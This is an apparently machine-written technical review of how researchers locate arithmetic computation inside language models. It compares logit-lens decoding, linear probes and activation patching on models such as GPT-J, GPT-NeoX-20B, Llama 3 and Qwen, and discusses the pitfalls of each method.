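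Small sums may also become readable at earlier layers because small numbers are more common in text, which could lead the lens to rank them higher on any prompt. Without measuring how the lens ranks the same numbers on problems with other answers, we can't tell whether this explains some of the difference.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used a different kind of measurement, mainly on the Llama 3.1 models. They skipped one layer at a time, measured how much this changed the later layers' work on future tokens, and calculated an average depth of processing from the effects. That average did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of steps in multi-step factual questions.

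The two results are compatible because they come from different measurements. The average depth reported by Csordás and colleagues concerns layers that supply information to later tokens, whereas the logit lens shows when one token outranks the others at the final position. Csordás and colleagues also applied the logit lens, and found that its predictions start to approach the final output around the middle of the network. They think the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token. If so, a large sum could go through the same layers as a small one, but its answer could need more refinement to outrank other tokens.

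### Operands in the readings after attention

Decoding GPT-NeoX-20B after attention as well as after the MLP shows the operands reaching the final position. In 49% of the large additions, the first operand is the top token after attention at some layer, on average at layer 21.4. The second operand is the top token after attention in 45%, on average at layer 21.0. Both averages are just under half of the model's depth. Neither operand appears among the top predictions after any MLP.

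Baeumel and colleagues conclude that attention brings in the operands and the MLPs combine them. In GPT-2 XL, however, the readings after attention and after the MLP look much alike, and operands appear in both. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 XL can't add because its attention and MLPs lack these separate roles. But the two models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't show that the lack of separate roles causes the failure.

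They also report that only one of the two operands surfaces in 64% of cases, and propose that the model treats this operand as the input to a function and represents the other less explicitly. The 64% figure is weak evidence for this. It seems to be a share of the problems in which at least one operand surfaced, since their subtraction figures only make sense that way. If the operands surfaced independently, at rates of 49% and 45%, only one would surface in 69% of those problems. The observed 64% is slightly lower, so one operand surfacing doesn't seem to make the other less likely to surface.

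A follow-up test used problems with three operands, such as "75 + 16 - 48 =". GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12% of them. In 62% of the problems, fewer than two operands surfaced, which Baeumel and colleagues suggest may explain the failures. But it can't explain all of them, because the model failed on at least 88% of the problems, so at least 26% of all the problems must have been failures in which two or more operands surfaced.

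Information can also affect the answer before the lens shows it clearly. The lens shows "+" most clearly after the attention step of layer 37, but in a patching experiment from the same paper, information about the operator already affected the answer at layer 14.

GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX-20B are old models, from 2019 and 2022. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 2024, has less than half as many parameters as GPT-NeoX-20B and solves 99.8% of three-digit additions in Yan's tests. Newer models may handle large additions differently from a model that gets a fifth of them wrong.

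### Llama 3: the probes succeed before the lens

Yan used prompts of the form "Calculate: 66+75 = ", ending in a space, and decoded at that space, which is the right position for Llama 3's tokeniser. For the lens test, Yan used 1,000 random additions of two three-digit numbers with a three-digit sum, and recorded the first layer at which the correct token ranked first.

The paper's preprint and published versions give different layers for where answers most often emerge. In the preprint's results, all answers first reach the top rank between layers 23 and 31, with a peak at layer 30 (45.4% of the samples). Its analysis puts the peak at layer 28. The published version's results extend the range to layer 32 and put the peak at layer 29 (22.3% of the samples), but its analysis puts it at layer 30.

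The published histogram suggests that a single peak is a poor summary. About 38% of the sums first reach the top rank at layers 25 to 27, only 8% at layer 28, and 43% at layers 29 and 30. There may be two groups of problems. Sorting them by the number of carries would be an easy way to check whether the later group is harder and to test the effect of difficulty on a newer model.

Yan's probes for the sum reach high accuracy much earlier. They perform near chance up to layer 8, improve sharply between layers 16 and 19, and stay near 100% from then on. However, each probe's task is easier than reading the whole sum, because it only has to distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, that differ only in their last digit.

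The last digit of a sum is normally a strict test, because a linear probe can't compute it from separately stored operands. But for sums from 500 to 509, the last digit increases with the size of the sum, so a linear probe can find it by adding the sizes of the operands, if the vector stores them precisely enough. The same problem affects Yan's probes for carries, which also approach their best accuracy by layer 19. The units column carries when the two last digits add up to 10 or more, and a linear probe can learn this threshold from the operands alone.

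The sharp improvement before layer 19 could therefore mean that the operands have reached the final position, not that the model has added them. Training probes for the operands at the same position and layers would help distinguish these explanations.

Other probes in the paper have the harder task of predicting the hundreds, tens and units digits of any three-digit sum. Their accuracy levels off only after layer 28 (88% of depth). If the units digit were available in one fixed form from layer 19, the units probe should have reached its best accuracy there. However, it was trained on about 800 problems, compared with 3,200 for each range of ten sums, so some of the delay may be due to the probe.

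A probe trained on the hundreds digit of sums provides better evidence that the later layers contain a real result. It also reads the hundreds digit of differences with nearly 90% accuracy at its best layer, and of products with nearly 80%. If the probe had learned to add the operands, it would fail on subtraction. Its accuracy on subtraction is uncertain, though, because the preprint's results section gave only 60–70%.

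### Does the order show computation rather than memory?

In both versions of the paper, information becomes readable in a fixed order. Probes first detect the structure of the problem, then carries and sums, then the separate digits. The answer token becomes readable last, through the lens. The preprint argues that this order supports "computation rather than memory". The published abstract says only that the results are consistent with a "computation-first account", and the published version acknowledges that probes and the lens can't show which information the model uses.

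The order in which information becomes readable would be weak evidence that a model calculates its answers, even if every probe worked perfectly. A model that had memorised whole sums would still have to identify the operands, retrieve the stored result and turn it into a token, so the token would again come last. A model that had memorised only column facts, such as 6 + 5 = 11, would produce carries before complete answers, much as a model that calculates would.

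The accuracy table in the same paper provides a stronger argument. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 84.6% of six-digit additions right, although its training text can have contained only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of such problems. The model therefore can't be recalling most of these answers whole, but it could still be combining memorised pieces.

### What the gap between probes and lens means

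The gap is clearest in Qwen3-4B. Wen and colleagues gave it 10,000 problems, each asking for the sum of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per token, so they decoded its state before each digit of the answer. They stopped each run at the first wrong digit so that no earlier mistake could affect the states they studied.

Up to layer 23, neither method can find the next digit. At layer 24 the linear probes suddenly succeed. The paper gives their accuracy as above 80% in one place and above 90% in another. The logit lens's accuracy stays low until layer 30 and then rises to a similar level.

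Wen and colleagues think that the digit is present from layer 24 in a form the unembedding can't decode, and that the layers from 30 onwards translate it into a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark give a similar account of GPT-J.

But the probe may instead be completing the addition itself, with layer 24 supplying only the column's own total and the carry from the right. Some of the details fit this reading. The total, the carry and the final digit all become readable at about the same layer, although a model that calculates step by step might be expected to have the total and the carry first. When Wen and colleagues probed for the carry in the outputs of attention and the MLPs separately, the sharpest improvements were in attention, which moves information between positions.

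High linear probe accuracy at layer 24 suggests that the model has already combined the column's digits by then. Totals of 3, 13 and 23 in a column all produce the digit 3. A linear probe can't learn this from the size of the total, because along a single scale it can assign each digit only one unbroken range. It also can't compute the answer digit from the column's three digits if they are stored separately.

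The probe's accuracy at layer 24 doesn't show that the model has already added the carry. Suppose the vector contains the last digit of the column's total, say 6, and separately a carry of 1. A linear probe can add these to get 7, and goes wrong only if the result passes 9. With three addends the average carry is about 1, so that happens in about one case in ten. A probe could therefore reach about 90% accuracy by adding the carry itself. The evidence favours a mostly finished result at layer 24, but the model could still add the carry later.

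Some of the gap may also come from how both papers used the lens. Yan's formula multiplies the intermediate state directly by the unembedding matrix, without the final normalisation, and Wen and colleagues describe their lens the same way. Omitting the normalisation can change how the lens ranks tokens, so it may miss an answer that a correct lens would find.

This seems to explain one of Yan's additional results. In two models specialised for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and AceMath-7B, all 1,000 answers first reach the top rank at the same layer, whereas in Llama they are spread over ten layers. Real variation between problems should produce some spread. A lens that works only on the last state, which the software has already normalised, would place every answer at the last layer. Repeating both studies with the normalisation included would show how much of the gap remains.

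*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) did include the final normalisation, and it gives a different kind of evidence that a model can have a finished sum before it produces its answer. It gave Gemma-2 9B sixteen examples in which every sum was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, so that the model would answer 7 to 3 + 3. It then compared the logits of 6 and 7 across layers with those from prompts with normal examples. The logits for the two kinds of prompt start to diverge noticeably after layer 25 of 42 (60% of depth), and the strongest shift towards the altered answer comes after layer 38 (90%).

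The paper concludes that the model first does ordinary addition and then adds one in the late layers. This is consistent with the model finishing a result and then processing it further. But similar curves before layer 25 could also mean that neither answer had formed yet, and the example is a single-digit sum that a model could easily have memorised.

Sun and colleagues directly tested whether their probes were doing the addition. In Gemma 2 2B, probes at layer 5 could already read the digits of both operands at "=", with accuracies between 88% and 100%, but probes could read the first digit of the sum with high accuracy only at much later layers. If readable operands were enough for a probe to do the addition, the probe at layer 5 should have read that digit too.

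This control is useful, but it can't rule out every version of the objection. The probes had only 560 training problems. That may be too few to learn addition from the format at layer 5, but enough to learn to finish the addition from a more convenient format at a later layer. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial and noisy information about the result, which is somewhere between reading a finished answer and calculating one.

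### Decoding when the model gets the answer wrong

Wrong answers are useful because the true digit differs from the one the model produced, so probes can't find both by reading the same information. Sun and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B made only 3,329 mistakes in about 320,000 three-digit addition problems, and all but one of the wrong answers had a wrong first digit. They chose 800 problems, balanced between right and wrong answers, and trained one set of probes to predict the digit the model produced and another to predict the true digit.

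Both kinds of probe exceed 90% accuracy in the last layers. If the model answers half of the test problems wrongly, a probe with more than 90% accuracy must find the true digit in more than 80% of those wrong cases. The model's state therefore seems to contain information about the right answer even when the model writes a different one. The results were similar for a mixture of addition and subtraction, and for another model, Phi-3.

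But the balanced selection suggests another explanation. If most errors occur on problems close to a boundary, such as sums just below 500, and most correctly solved problems are further away, a probe could learn that a state on the border between 4 and 5 usually belongs to an error. It could then find the true digit by choosing the one the model didn't give, even if the model hadn't represented that digit as the correct one. A fairer test would include correctly solved problems just as close to a boundary.

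The true digit is harder to recover in Qwen3-4B. Wen and colleagues report that probes on the last layer identify the produced digit with 98.81% accuracy and the true digit with 94.85%. The second figure is weak evidence that the probe can find the true digit when the model is wrong, because a probe that only read the produced digit would also be right whenever the model was. Replacing the model's digits with those from a probe for the true digit corrected only 32% of the errors and introduced errors in about 2% of the correct digits.

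Most of these errors seem to come from misjudged carries. In one of the paper's examples, the model adds 651507672825, 369229089834 and 294552136401. It starts correctly with 131528 but then writes 9 instead of 8. The digits in that column are 7, 9 and 2, which add up to 18, so the correct digit is 8 unless the lower digits produce a carry. Those lower digits add up to 899,060, just short of the million needed for a carry. The model would write 9 if it had carried a one anyway.

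Wen and colleagues describe this closeness with a quantity they call the carry potential:

$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

Here $r_j$ is the total of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In the example, $\Phi$ is about 0.899, so the carry is 0. Their hypothesis is that the model estimates $\Phi$ with a small error and then rounds down its estimate. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a wrong carry is

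$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point and $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The value that best fits Qwen3-4B is $\sigma \approx 0.05$. The formula then gives an error rate of about 2% for the example, 42% at $\Phi = 0.99$ and practically zero at $\Phi = 0.5$. The "noise" is imprecision rather than chance, since the model always chose its most likely token and would repeat the same mistake on the same prompt.

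The observed errors follow this pattern fairly well, with peaks near whole numbers and few errors halfway between them ($R^2 = 0.80$). 93% of the 705 errors at the fifth digit of the answer are off by exactly one. The estimated imprecision grows to 0.12 with four addends and 0.25 with five.

These are largely the same problems that a model that looks ahead only one column would get wrong. With two addends, if the digits in the next column add up to 9, $\Phi$ lies between 0.90 and 1.10. But a model with an imprecise estimate still uses the columns further right to some extent, which could explain why Gemma-7B did slightly better than the one-column rule predicts.

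Wen and colleagues also rebuilt each digit from two probes, one for the column's own total and one for the carry, and used the result to correct the model's output. This got 86.7% of digits right. Supplying the true carry raised the figure to 96.0%, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the information about the carry is less reliable than the information about the column total.

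They also tried to change the carry in the last layer by pushing states along the line from a typical state with digit 4 and carry 1 to one with digit 5 and carry 2. The output switched from 4 to 5, and states of wrong answers near the boundary needed a smaller push than those of typical correct answers. This is weaker evidence for a carry signal than it seems, because the two reference states also differ in the output digit, and pushing a last-layer state towards "5" should make the model write 5 whatever the carry.

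An off-by-one error is not necessarily a carry error, since the model could also have added the column's digits incorrectly. A probe for the column's total was right in 89% of cases on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the model usually seems to represent the total correctly even when its answer is wrong. Where the probe failed, the model's states did not cluster near the boundaries between neighbouring digits, and Wen and colleagues treat these cases as a separate kind of failure.

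## Activation patching: which layers change the answer

Decoding doesn't show which layers the model relies on, so the next step is activation patching. Stolfo and colleagues established the approach for arithmetic, and later studies have reused their procedure and score. Their models are now old. The main one, GPT-J, came out in 2021 and solved only 68% of their problems, even with two worked examples in the prompt.

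They treat patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is a change of operands, the outcome is the probability of each answer, and the intermediate step is the output of one attention block or MLP at one token position. Neural networks suit this framework unusually well. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that researchers know a network's causal structure exactly and can intervene on any part of it. But most of the parts have no obvious meaning.

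### Patching one component at a time

The procedure needs two problems with the same operation but different operands, such as 143 + 81 = 224 and 120 + 75 = 195.

1. Run the model on "143 + 81 =" and store the output of every attention block and MLP at every position.
2. Run it on "120 + 75 =" and record the probabilities of 224 and 195.
3. Run it on "120 + 75 =" again, but replace one output, such as that of the layer 19 MLP at "=", with the stored one. The later layers then run as usual on the altered vector.
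4. Record the two probabilities again.

The researcher repeats this for every component and position and averages the results over many pairs. For GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues used 50 pairs for each of six phrasings of each of the four basic operations, 1,200 in total. They kept all operands and results between 1 and 300 so that each was a single token.

Their score for a component $z$ is its indirect effect:

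$$\mathrm{IE}(z)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*_z(r)-P(r)}{P(r)}+\frac{P(r')-P^*_z(r')}{P^*_z(r')}\right]$$

$r$ is the result of the stored problem (224), and $r'$ is the result of the problem the model is solving (195). $P$ is a probability before the patch, and $P^*_z$ is the probability after it. Suppose the patch raises the probability of 224 from 0.02 to 0.30 and lowers that of 195 from 0.60 to 0.40. The term for 224 is 0.28/0.02 = 14, the term for 195 is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, and half their sum is 7.25.

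Almost all of this score comes from the small starting probability of 224. If 224 had started at 0.002 and gained the same 28 percentage points, the score would be 70.25. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, reran the experiment on GPT-J and found that the inserted answer usually has a tiny probability before the patch, so its term makes up most of the score. Dividing by that probability magnifies the differences between layers, so the score's very sharp peak comes partly from the formula.

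Stolfo and colleagues also tried a version based on logarithms:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\log}(z)=\big[\log P^*_z(r)-\log P(r)\big]+\big[\log P(r')-\log P^*_z(r')\big]$$

With this version, the example scores 3.11, and the tenfold smaller starting probability raises the score only to 5.35. This version equals the change in the logit difference (224 minus 195), which is the measure Zhang and Nanda recommend. Both versions picked out the same components in GPT-J, so the location of the peak is more trustworthy than its height.

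### Which components matter in GPT-J

Three groups of components had large effects. The earliest was the first layer's MLP at the operand tokens, which is unsurprising because those tokens differ between the prompts. The other two, both at the final position, were attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20, with the largest effects at layers 19 and 20. The MLP effect peaked at about the same place for all four operations. Changing the operation instead of the operands produced a similar pattern.

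This suggests that attention brings the operands to the final position and the late MLPs turn them into a result. But a large effect alone doesn't show whether a component carries the operands or the result, since both differ between the prompts.

To separate them, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of problems that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries operands should still disturb the answer, because the patched run contains parts of two different problems. Patching one that carries only the result should have almost no effect, because it replaces 32 with 32.

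The late MLPs seem to carry the result. When the two prompts had different results, the MLPs in the second half of the model at the final position accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs. When the results were the same, they accounted for 4.4%. The total is a sum of $\log(\mathrm{IE}+1)$ over every MLP at every position, so it excludes attention. The curve for attention had the same shape in both cases, with a peak at layer 13. Attention therefore seems to carry the operands rather than the result, which is some evidence against the idea that GPT-J calculates the sum at the second operand and copies it to the end.

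The fall from 40.2% to 4.4% probably overstates the change, because the score itself works differently when the results match. With $r=r'$, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{IE}(z)=\frac{\big(P^*_z(r)-P(r)\big)^2}{2\,P(r)\,P^*_z(r)}$$

No answer now starts with a tiny probability, so every score shrinks. Squaring the change also reduces small effects more than large ones. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.60, and one component lowers it to 0.30 while another lowers it to 0.50. Their terms for that answer differ by a factor of 5 in the original formula, but their scores differ by a factor of 15 in the simplified one. A group of components with modest effects would therefore lose some of its share even if it carried operands.

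Two other results don't depend on comparing scores between the experiments. The most influential late MLPs are in layers 19 and 20 when the two problems have different results, but in layers 14 to 18 when they have the same result. In the same-result experiment, patches at layers 19 and 20 were the most likely to turn a wrong answer into the right one, while patches at layers 14 to 17 were the most likely to do the reverse. If the MLP output at layer 19 can correct the answer to a different problem with the same result, it must carry information about that result.

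### Other models and three operands

The pattern held in three other models, and in GPT-J with numbers written as words. Goat is a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic. The percentages are the late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect.

| Model and problems | Accuracy | Share, different results | Share, same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, number words | 81.3% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
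| Pythia 2.8B | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 97.2% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | 85.6% | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 0.9% | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 39.7% | 24.7% | 13.6% |

LLaMA and Goat write one digit per token, so the researchers tested them only on problems with single-digit results. These two rows are therefore weak evidence about longer answers.

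Before fine-tuning, Pythia solved almost none of the three-operand problems, and the only late MLP with a notable effect was in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of each of 29 problem types. Its accuracy rose to about 40%, and the MLPs in the middle and later layers had a larger effect on the answer, as in the two-operand case. So this pattern appeared along with the ability to solve the problems, at least in this model.

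But the same-result control gives a much weaker result for three operands. The late MLPs of the fine-tuned model keep more than half of their share, compared with a tenth to a quarter in the two-operand experiments. One possible reason is that three-operand problems have intermediate results. For example, (20 + 4) × 2 and (10 + 6) × 3 both equal 48, but the sums in brackets are 24 and 16. If late MLPs carry those sums, patching these MLPs will disturb the answer even though the final results match. The model also still gets most of these problems wrong, which makes any effect harder to interpret.

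Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied the same score to newer models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B. They gave the models no worked examples and kept only problems the model solved. In Llama 3 8B, the middle and late MLPs at the final position again had strong effects. Only a few attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, had a large effect. Each copied information from one operand or the operator to the final position.

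They then checked whether these components are enough on their own by replacing every other component's output with its average over many arithmetic prompts. The remaining components scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every component averaged. The scale uses the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean the model kept 96% of its accuracy. If the right answer has a logit of 29 and a wrong answer has 30, the model's top answer is wrong, but the ratio is still 0.97.

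### Why the control can't identify where the sum was calculated

The same-result control tests what a component's output depends on, but not whether that component was the first to combine the operands. For example, if Kantamneni and Tegmark are right about GPT-J, MLPs 14 to 18 have already calculated 224 and MLP 19 only helps translate it. The output of MLP 19 then depends on the sum, but not on which operands produced it. Patching it has a large effect when the sums differ and almost none when they match, as it would if MLP 19 had done the addition.

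Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general problem. Inserting a late component's stored output can bring back the answer even if an earlier component computed it, because the late component had already received the results of all the earlier layers.

Not every numerical answer seems to need the late MLPs, since their share is much lower when GPT-J only copies a number from the prompt. But a sum might reach them in a form that needs converting when a copied number doesn't, so this doesn't settle whether the late MLPs compute the sum.

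### Patches that would separate calculation from translation

A useful first test is to replace the whole vector at the final position with the one from another problem, one layer at a time. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, did this on three-digit additions in the base version of Llama 3 8B, counting a patch as successful only if the model produced the other problem's exact sum. Up to layer 16, replacing the vector at the final position never worked, while replacing the vectors at all the other positions worked about 99% of the time. From layer 17 on, the results were reversed.

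Yan also removed attention from a given layer onwards. Removing it from layer 17 on reduced accuracy to about zero, but removing it from layer 18 on made almost no difference. (The paper's text says that attention is already dispensable at layer 17, but its table contradicts this. The table fits the patching better, because Yan patched the vector after each layer, so attention in layer 17 had already run.)

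Yan calls this point the "result-writing boundary", but the experiment doesn't establish that the result is written there, because replacing the whole vector works equally well whether it holds two separate operands or their sum. It shows only that by the end of layer 17 the final position has all the information it needs to produce the answer. If the model calculates the sum at that position, it could do so in layer 17 or later.

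Patching single MLP outputs can narrow this down, if the researcher looks for the earliest MLP that carries the result instead of the MLP with the largest effect. An MLP that translates a finished sum could easily have a larger effect than the MLP that calculated it, because its output is closer in form to the model's answer. In GPT-J, MLPs 14 to 18 had the largest late effects when the results matched, so their outputs still depend on the operands. This favours the account of Stolfo and colleagues over one in which those layers finish the sum, but it isn't decisive, because the output of an MLP partway through an addition could depend on both the operands and the sum.

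A more selective method, path patching, changes what one component passes to another while everything else receives the original output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain it with a model that has a single layer. Leaving out normalisation, its logits are

$$W_U\,x + W_U\,a + W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}(x+a)$$

where $x$ is the starting vector and $a$ the output of attention. The attention output appears twice. Replacing it only in the middle term measures its direct effect on the logits, and replacing it only inside the MLP measures the effect that passes through the MLP. (McGrath and colleagues reserve "indirect effect" for this second kind. The score of Stolfo and colleagues includes both, so it corresponds to what McGrath and colleagues call the total effect.)

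A researcher could patch the output of MLP 19 in GPT-J and let it reach the logits while keeping all later layers at their original outputs. If most of the shift towards 224 remains, MLP 19 writes the result in a form that the unembedding can use. If most of it disappears, later layers have to process the result first. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right, MLPs 14 to 18 should act mainly through later MLPs, and direct effects should start around layer 19. But MLP 19 would also have a strong direct effect if it calculated the sum and wrote it out in one step.

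Changing the input to the late MLPs would be more informative. With path patching, a researcher can give MLPs 19 and 20 an input in which only the contributions of earlier attention blocks come from another problem. The outputs of these MLPs should shift towards the other problem's sum if they calculate the sum from operands that attention delivered, but should change little if they translate a sum that earlier MLPs have built.

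The researcher can then replace only the earlier MLPs' outputs with those from another problem that has the same sum. A translating MLP's output should stay the same, but the output should change if the MLP gets information about the operands from the earlier MLPs. The researcher can also replace a vector's components only along the directions that encode one quantity, but has to find those directions first.

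### How the score and the prompts affect the result

A score can be high because a patch damages the model. In the example above, suppose the probability of 224 stays at 0.02 while that of 195 falls from 0.60 to 0.03, with the lost probability going to unrelated tokens. The original score is then 9.5, higher than the 7.25 for the patch that moved the model towards 224. The logarithmic version gives 3.0, almost the same as the 3.11 for the successful patch. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than any other measure, but they warn that it has this weakness and advise checking both answers separately.

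Plain probabilities and rankings have other problems. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Rankings, like the emergence layer, credit only the layer that happens to push the answer into first place.

The choice of prompts also favours some components. Suppose a researcher runs "120 + 75 =" and replaces an attention output that carries only the first operand with the corresponding output from a stored run on "143 + 81 =". If the model then adds correctly, it should answer 143 + 75 = 218, which is neither 224 nor 195. The patch has changed the operand as intended, but the term for 224 doesn't measure this effect. In general, inserting one of several necessary inputs doesn't produce the other answer, although corrupting any one of them destroys the original answer. Since the term for the inserted answer dominates the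 score, pairs that differ in both operands tend to understate the role of attention compared with MLPs that carry the whole result. Pairs that differ in one operand, such as "143 + 81 =" and "143 + 52 =", avoid this.

Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the operand tokens instead of using a second problem. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-J. For addition and subtraction, a second problem gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did, while for multiplication the results were nearly the same. On factual questions, noise gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend using a second valid prompt, because noise can disrupt the model's normal processing as well as removing information.

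Zhang and Nanda saw this in a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Certain attention heads normally give the right name 58% of their attention on average. With noise, these heads split their attention between the names, 26% to 21%. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that guide these heads, the model recovered fully from a swapped name but only about halfway from the noise.

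### States that the model never produces by itself

Even when both problems are valid, patching mixes information from the two. After a patch at MLP 19, the vector at "=" contains information about 120 and 75 from the earlier layers and about 224 from the inserted output. The model would never produce this combination on an ordinary prompt, so its later layers may respond unusually.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce states outside a model's natural range. In constructed examples, such a state activated a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and still produced the behaviour the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes these cases from harmless ones, in which the unnatural part of the state lies in directions that don't affect later layers.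 In a real network, nobody knows in advance which patches succeed for the right reason, so any method for telling the two kinds of case apart is hard to test.

For arithmetic, pairs of problems with the same sum offer a partial check on whether mixing activations from two runs disrupts the model. Inserting an MLP output from "130 + 94 =" into a run on "143 + 81 =" should leave the answer at 224. If the model makes mistakes, either the inserted output carries information about the operands or the mixing itself is disruptive. If it keeps answering correctly, the mixing is probably harmless, at least for that pair of problems. In GPT-J, the patches at layers 19 and 20 did fairly well on this check, since they tended to correct more answers than they spoiled.

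### Later layers can compensate

Removing an important component can also have little effect, because later layers make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a seven-billion-parameter language model that was completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from unrelated prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and the late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less. For middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

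Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit when the head was removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

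Perhaps 30% of this compensation comes from the final normalisation, which involves no backup mechanism at all. Removing an output usually makes the final vector smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which increases everything that is left. If $S$ is the size of the vector before the removal and $S'$ the size after it, and no other component reacts, the logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

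where $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the change in the head's own contribution. With a logit of 15, a direct loss of 0.5 and a vector that shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the terms are 0.30 and −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21.

Neither study tested arithmetic, but compensation seems likely in arithmetic too. If a patch replaces the output of MLP 19 while information about both operands remains at the "=" position, later MLPs could recompute the original sum. Layer 19 may therefore contribute to the addition even if patching it has only a weak effect.

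Keeping the later layers' outputs fixed prevents them from compensating, but it also removes any effect that normally passes through them. The alternative is to patch several neighbouring layers together. On factual questions, Zhang and Nanda found that this typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects from patching the same layers one at a time. They recommend trying single layers first, and attributing the effect of a joint patch to the whole group.

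## Why decoding and patching point to different layers

Decoding and patching can disagree about where an answer appears, even in the same model on the same problems. This happens in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers that writes one digit per token, when it does multiplications such as 7 × 24 = 168. Researchers have tried the logit lens, a linear probe, patching, and a newer method that describes internal states in words. The evidence comes from informal sources, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong and a comment by Joshua Batson of Anthropic, so the exact layers could change in a more careful study.

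### Patching works before the lens shows the digit

Batson recorded the residual stream for many problems of the form "For example 7x24=168". The state at "=" produces the 1, the state at "1" produces the 6, and the state at "6" produces the 8. Batson then tried to make the model write a different answer by replacing these states in three ways:

1. with the states from a single problem that has the other answer
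2. with the average states over all problems that have the other answer
3. with a separate average for each digit, taken over all problems that have that digit in that place.

When patched at layer 20, the model was very unlikely to write the inserted answer. The effect of patching grew over layers 22 to 24, depending on the digit and the type of patch, and reached its maximum by layer 24. The logit lens output had barely started to change by then. A researcher who relied on the lens would look for the multiplication in the last four layers, although the state at layer 24 already determines the answer.

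Some of this lag is expected, because the lens skips the remaining layers, while a patched state passes through them and can still be converted into a readable digit.

The averages are better evidence that layer 24 holds a result than the state from a single problem. Swapping in a single state would also work if it held only the operands and later layers multiplied them. Because 168 is also 8 × 21 and 6 × 28, averaging over these problems blurs the operands but keeps the answer. Some information about the operands remains, since every product that ends in 5 has an operand that ends in 5.

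Products that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would allow a stricter test. A final 1 comes from 1 × 1, 3 × 7, 7 × 3 or 9 × 9, and a final 3 comes from 1 × 3, 3 × 1, 7 × 9 or 9 × 7. For all four final digits, each operand ends in 1, 3, 7 and 9 equally often. If the model only stored the two operands separately, the average states for these four digits would contain the same information about the operands' last digits. So if one of these averages makes the model write 1 rather than 3, that average must contain information about the product.

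The state at layer 20 may contain the necessary information even though patching it had a weak effect. Batson replaced the states at "=" and the answer digits, but the operand positions still held the original problem. Attention after layer 20 could bring in the original operands and override the patch. To test this, a researcher could swap the states at layer 20 and also block attention to the operands from layer 21 on. If the model then wrote the other answer, the states at layer 20 would already have contained enough information to produce it.

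Yan's experiments on two versions of Llama 3 8B show a similar lag. Patching works from layer 17 on, but the sum does not rank first in the lens until layers 23 to 32. The missing normalisation may account for some of the gap.

When patching works at a layer where the lens doesn't show the answer, the layer where the answer first appears in the lens is a poor guide to where the model calculates it. Averages over problems with the same answer can help show whether the layers in between calculate the answer or only translate it.

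### An operator that matters long before it becomes readable

The gap is even wider for the plus sign in GPT-NeoX-20B. Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output at the final position, one layer at a time, with the output from a problem that differed in one operand or in the operator. For example, they ran "78 + 62" with an attention output from "78 − 62". At layer 14, changing the operator this way lowered the probability of the correct result by more than 30%. The effect is partial, so layer 14 probably isn't the only layer that brings in the operator. They conclude that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings information about the problem to the final position.

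The logit lens doesn't reliably show "+" until layer 37 on large additions and layer 36 on small ones. On subtractions, it shows "−" at layer 30. Using the lens to date the operator's arrival would give an estimate 23 layers too late for large additions.

The small additions also show that the readable "+" can't be what makes the model add, because their answers already rank first from layers 32 to 34, before "+" appears at layer 36. The late "+" may just reflect a tendency to repeat a symbol from the prompt.

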